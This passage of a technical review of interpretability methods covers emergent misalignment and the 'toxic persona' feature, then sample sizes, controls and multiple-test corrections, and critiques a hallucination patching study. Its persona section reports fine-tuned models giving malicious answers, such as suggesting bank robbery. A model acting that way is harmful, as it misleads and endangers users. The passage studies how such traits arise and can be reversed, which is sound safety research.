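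Glass and colleagues suspect that the steering direction no longer controls the recovered behaviour, but they did not test this. A researcher could do so by subtracting the original edit from the fine-tuned weights and comparing the result with an unedited model that had the same training. If the subtraction made the answers longer, the edit was still active. If it left their length unchanged, training had probably bypassed the edit.

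### Persona features

The distinction between a component and a behaviour also matters when training introduces a trait by accident. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it at OpenAI with 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

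To find components responsible for the change, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared each feature's average activation before and after the harmful fine-tuning, on 44 questions that tended to bring out misaligned answers. From the 1,000 most promising features, they kept the ten that produced the most misalignment when used to steer the original model without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.

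The strongest feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The subtraction result is more independent evidence, because the researchers had picked the ten features for their effect on the original model.

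They suggest that pre-training gives the model many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make bad advice more likely, and this also makes their other behaviour more likely. This would explain why narrow training has broad effects, and why the same features appeared in models that had learned from different kinds of bad advice.

The toxic persona feature doesn't account for the whole trait. Steering with it made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make its answers less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. Models trained on different data misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any of these patterns. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, but the models still scored zero for misalignment. The share of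 bad examples needed for visible misalignment was between 25% and 75%, depending on the field. The feature may therefore be useful as an early warning, but its activity alone doesn't measure behaviour.

Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% in a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Using a similar number of examples of good health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, a difference that testing with only the 44 questions would have missed. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in a different field mostly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour and does less to reverse what the model originally learned.

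Other teams reproduced this broad misalignment at around the same time. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues found it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. In some experiments, they changed only one weight matrix and restricted the change to its simplest form, the product of one column of numbers and one row. So a very small change to the weights can cause broad misalignment. These results confirm the behaviour in other models, but they don't show that the toxic persona feature has a counterpart in them.

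It is also unknown whether fine-tuning could produce the trait without these features. Subtracting a feature from a finished model shows that the model now relies on it, but training might have produced the trait another way if the feature had been unavailable, just as it apparently worked around Glass and colleagues' edits. To test this, a researcher could hold the feature at its normal level throughout the harmful fine-tuning, then remove that constraint and measure the model's answers. Lu and colleagues mention a related proposal by Chen and colleagues (2025) to steer a model during training to prevent unwanted changes in character.

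### When a trait doesn't spread

Attempts to train a good character often affect behaviour too narrowly, the opposite problem from emergent misalignment. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A component that accounts for good behaviour in those contexts may have little influence elsewhere. Anyone claiming that a component fixes a lasting trait should therefore test it on tasks unlike those used in training, just as the corridor agent had to be tested with new goals and starting squares.

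Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework deals with how often a trait appears, so a researcher would still need interventions to find the component that produces it.

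## Checking the result: controls, sample size and rival explanations

A study of components usually ends with a claim such as "this direction determines where the agent goes", which can easily go beyond what the experiment showed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims and evidence into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one.

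| Level | What it establishes | Example from the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The component and the outcome vary together | Runs with m = +1 on the first step end at 5 |
| Intervention | Changing the component changes the outcome on average | Writing 8 into g raises the average final position |
| Counterfactual | This particular run would have ended differently | This run ended at 5, but would have ended at 8 if g had been 8 |

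An edit can change where every run ends without changing the overall distribution of outcomes. Suppose half of all runs have goal 5 and half have goal −5, and a researcher reverses the sign of g in every run. Each run now ends at the other square, but half the runs still end at each. Comparing each run with its own unedited version would reveal the effect.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify because they require a model of what stays fixed when the component changes. A researcher can partly address this by saving the random numbers used for sampling and replaying the run with the edit. The answer still depends on the sampling procedure, since two procedures with identical probabilities can turn the same random number into different tokens. A claim about a concept, such as "without this goal the agent would have turned left", also requires knowing which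 activations hold the goal.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that between 47% and 54% were worded more strongly than the method supported, depending on how strictly they read phrases such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the classifying, and seven of them agreed unanimously on a claim's level only 34% of the time. Joshi and colleagues also classify the common verb "encodes" inconsistently, as a claim at the highest level in their coding guide but as association in their checklist for authors. It is safer to describe the experiment, for example "adding this direction once, at the first step, raised the share of runs ending at the left-hand goal from 10% to 50%".

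Authors use the checklist to state what they measured, the level of their method, the level of their claim and whether the two levels match. They also state which alternative explanations remain, what they varied to test robustness, and where the result applies. For a claim about long-run behaviour, they should add the horizon and whether the intervention was one-off or sustained.

### How many rollouts

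Suppose an outcome occurs in a share p of rollouts, and a researcher wants to detect a change of d. With n independent rollouts in each arm, the difference between the arms has a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/n). The usual 5% threshold requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing it, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives

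n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p)/d² ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d².

At p = 0.5, detecting a change of ten percentage points takes 400 rollouts per arm, and detecting five points takes 1,600. With 24 per arm, a study could reliably detect only changes of about 41 points or more. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator based on the same kind of approximation.

The formula assumes independent rollouts, but rollouts from the same prompt or maze tend to have similar outcomes. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that, for a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large.

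In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If those questions were starting situations, one rollout from each of 400 situations would give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while 20 rollouts from each of 20 situations would give 6.8. Beyond a few rollouts per situation, adding situations is better than adding more rollouts to each.

Running both arms from the same situations and analysing the difference within each situation also helps, because this removes variation in difficulty. It doesn't remove variation in the effect itself, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's measured effect changes considerably from input to input.

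Making a model always choose its most likely token removes sampling noise but also changes the behaviour under study. In another of Miller's examples, which uses true-or-false questions, this raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

### Testing many layers

If a researcher tests 28 layers at the 5% level and none has any effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/28 ≈ 0.0018. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more permissive and limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared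 significant.

Correcting the threshold to 0.0018 raises the 16 in the sample-size formula to about 31, so each layer needs nearly 800 rollouts per arm instead of 400. Choosing a layer in a small pilot and then testing only that layer on new situations usually takes fewer rollouts.

The new situations should differ in kind from the old ones, as they should when testing a learned map. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which the discovered circuit changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts, and other work in which an explanation matched the data used to find it but failed elsewhere.

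### Controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper runs a similar test on a language model with random weights. Some activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe also scored above chance.

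Correcting for multiple tests removes the weak correlations, but other effects are well above chance even in a random network. The paper therefore recommends comparing the trained network with a randomised one. This comparison is often uninformative for long-run behaviour, because a random agent rarely makes progress. Intervening on other components of the trained network is usually a more useful control.

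Such a control should match the real intervention in everything except content. A random direction should have the same length and be added at the same layer and steps. One random direction isn't enough, because the effects of random directions can vary widely, as they did in the Sokoban experiments. The chosen direction would beat 19 random ones by chance 1 time in 20. For patching, the best control is often a state from another run with the same outcome as the run being patched. Patching in this state also disturbs the network, but the state carries no information that should change the result.

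*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method that began by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference had to be a false alarm. The earlier method also checked that the measurement could detect changes with known effects. To claim that an intervention has no effect, a researcher should first set the largest difference that would be negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit is five points, an interval from −2 to +3 supports the claim, but one from −12 to +9 doesn't.

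More data and better controls reduce statistical error, but they can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same results. A precisely measured effect may still depend on unnatural activations, self-repair may hide a component's real effect, and several algorithms may fit the results equally well.

### Looking at the results early

Researchers often check their results during an experiment and stop once the difference looks convincing. With ordinary statistics, ten evenly spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity, published in July 2026, gives intervals that stay valid no matter how many times researchers check.

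The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and a score between 0 and 1 for each trial. The method then produces a confidence sequence, which is an interval Cₙ after every trial n such that

P(θ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the true average score and δ is the accepted risk of error, for example 0.05. The simplest version spreads that risk over all possible stopping points. It allows δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) at trial n, which adds up to δ over all n, and uses the interval

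average so far ± √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)).

After 400 trials this is ±14 points, compared with ±7 for the corresponding interval that permits only one look.

A second version uses betting. For each candidate average m, it starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(Y − m) after each score Y, choosing λ from earlier results. If m is the true average, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the method rules out any m whose stake reaches 20. Suppose every score is 0.97, m is 0.90 and λ is ½. The stake then grows by 3.5% per trial and passes 20 on the 88th.

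In GPT-2-small, Asiaee tested whether restoring a set of 13 attention heads recovered at least 90% of the model's normal preference for the correct name. The betting version confirmed that it did after 102 trials, while the simpler version needed 1,875. The betting version saves this many trials only when scores vary little. If rollouts are scored as success or failure and the two outcomes are about equally common, the scores vary as much as scores between 0 and 1 can, so it would save far fewer trials.

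The method also lets researchers concentrate on suspected failures, as long as they give the oversampled cases less weight. Suppose one kind of edit makes up 10% of the declared interventions but 55% of those tested. Each trial of that edit then gets a weight of 0.10/0.55 ≈ 0.18. In Asiaee's experiments, oversampling did not reduce the number of trials needed overall. With high-fidelity explanations, certifying one case took a median of 3,800 trials instead of 1,217.

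The guarantee assumes that each trial draws a new input, so several rollouts from one situation should count as a single averaged score. A researcher comparing K components should divide δ by K. The result applies only to the declared interventions. For example, one simplified image classifier matched the original classifier in 99% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

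### A claim about hallucination

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, April 2026) argues that a language model commits to a false answer almost as soon as it starts writing. On this account, hallucination is an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The evidence comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model.

Akarlar sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts and classified them by searching for expected words. For 27 prompts, at least two answers were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For eight of these prompts, he then copied the activation at one layer from a correct run into a hallucinated run, or the reverse, at the step after the first generated token. He ran three trials per prompt, or 24 for each layer and direction.

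Copying a hallucinated state into a correct run produced a hallucination in up to 87.5% of trials, at layer 20. Copying a correct state into a hallucinated run produced a correct answer in at most 33.3%, at layer 24. Akarlar compares both figures with a baseline of 10.4%, the share of correct answers when the model answered the same prompts again without a patch.

The correction figure is 8 successes in 24 trials, with a 95% interval of 18% to 53% if the trials are independent. If the three trials for each prompt always agreed, there would be only eight independent observations, and the interval would widen to about 11% to 66%.

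The choice of layer is a bigger problem. The average correction rate across layers was 16.0%. If that were the true rate at every layer, the best of 28 layers would reach at least 33.3% about 55% of the time. Likewise, if the true corruption rate were 68.5% at every layer, the best layer would reach at least 87.5% about 58% of the time. The observed spread between layers is no greater than chance would produce, so the study gives no good reason to single out layer 20 or 24. The p-value of 0.025 for the correction rate against the baseline is also above the threshold of 0.0018, adjusted for testing 28 layers. Akarlar acknowledges the small samples and the lack of adjustment for multiple tests, and calls the best-layer results exploratory.

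The study also reports several different figures for patching layer 20 at a single step:

| Analysis | Correction | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of all layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Comparison of different steps | 29.2% at best | 58% to 67% |
| Comparison of one to four patched steps | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Comparison with controls | 33.3% | Not reported |

The last correction figure is labelled "layer 20" but matches the result for layer 24 in the first analysis. The drop in corruption from 87.5% to 58.3% is expected after picking the highest of 28 noisy results. The claim that correction requires sustained intervention is based on a rise from 12.5% with one patched step to 33.3% with four, but another analysis reached 29.2% with one patched step.

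### The missing control

All the study's controls are for correction. For corruption, Akarlar uses the 10.4% baseline, but that is the rate of correct answers. The relevant comparison is how often a correct run turns into a hallucination when the model continues it unpatched or patched with a state from another correct run.

A rival explanation is that restarting generation lets the model answer again, whatever the patch contains. In the original sampling, answers to the 27 prompts were correct 32% of the time and hallucinated 55% of the time. These rates alone would make correction look rare and corruption look common, even with no difference in stability. Even the eight prompts with the fewest correct answers averaged 16% correct, the same as the average correction rate across layers.

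Comparing the steps supports this explanation. According to its methods, the study tested step 0, before the model has generated anything. Both kinds of run have identical states at that point, so the patch replaces a state with itself. Yet Akarlar reports corruption of 58% to 67% at all the steps tested. If that range includes step 0, most of the corruption occurred without any effective intervention.

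*Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment*, a study of the same model, provides a further reason for doubt. It compared swapped states with controls that included random states and a run's own state. Swaps had negligible effects below about two thirds of the network's depth and changed the output immediately above it. In Akarlar's data, corruption was at least 54% at every layer, including the first. The experiments differ, but a real effect of the patched state would probably depend more on depth than corruption did in Akarlar's data.

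### What survives, and how to settle the rest

The sampling result is the best supported because it needs no intervention. The same prompt often led to both correct and false answers, although the word search may have misclassified some. Differences between the two groups usually appeared right after the first token, but this doesn't establish commitment, since different first tokens lead to different next-token predictions anyway.

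A probe on the prompt's activations also predicted how often each prompt led to hallucination, with a correlation of 0.78. This does not show causation, and the correlation mostly reflects differences between kinds of prompt. It was −0.05 among prompts about invented people and places, and −0.20 among prompts with a false premise.

To test the asymmetry, a researcher could fix one layer in advance, keep the first generated token of each run, and continue from there in four ways:

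1. without a patch;
2. with a state from another run that had the same outcome;
3. with a state from a run that had the opposite outcome;
4. with a random change of the same size as in the third condition.

The effect of the patched content is the difference between the third condition and the second. If the attractor account is right, this difference should be large for correct runs and small for hallucinated runs. If the model is only answering again, it should be close to zero for both.

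Comparing two such differences takes twice as many runs per condition as testing one, or about 32p(1 − p)/d². Detecting an asymmetry of 20 points therefore takes about 200 continuations per condition, ideally each from a different prompt. At the rate Akarlar found usable prompts, the researcher would have to screen about 450 to get that many.
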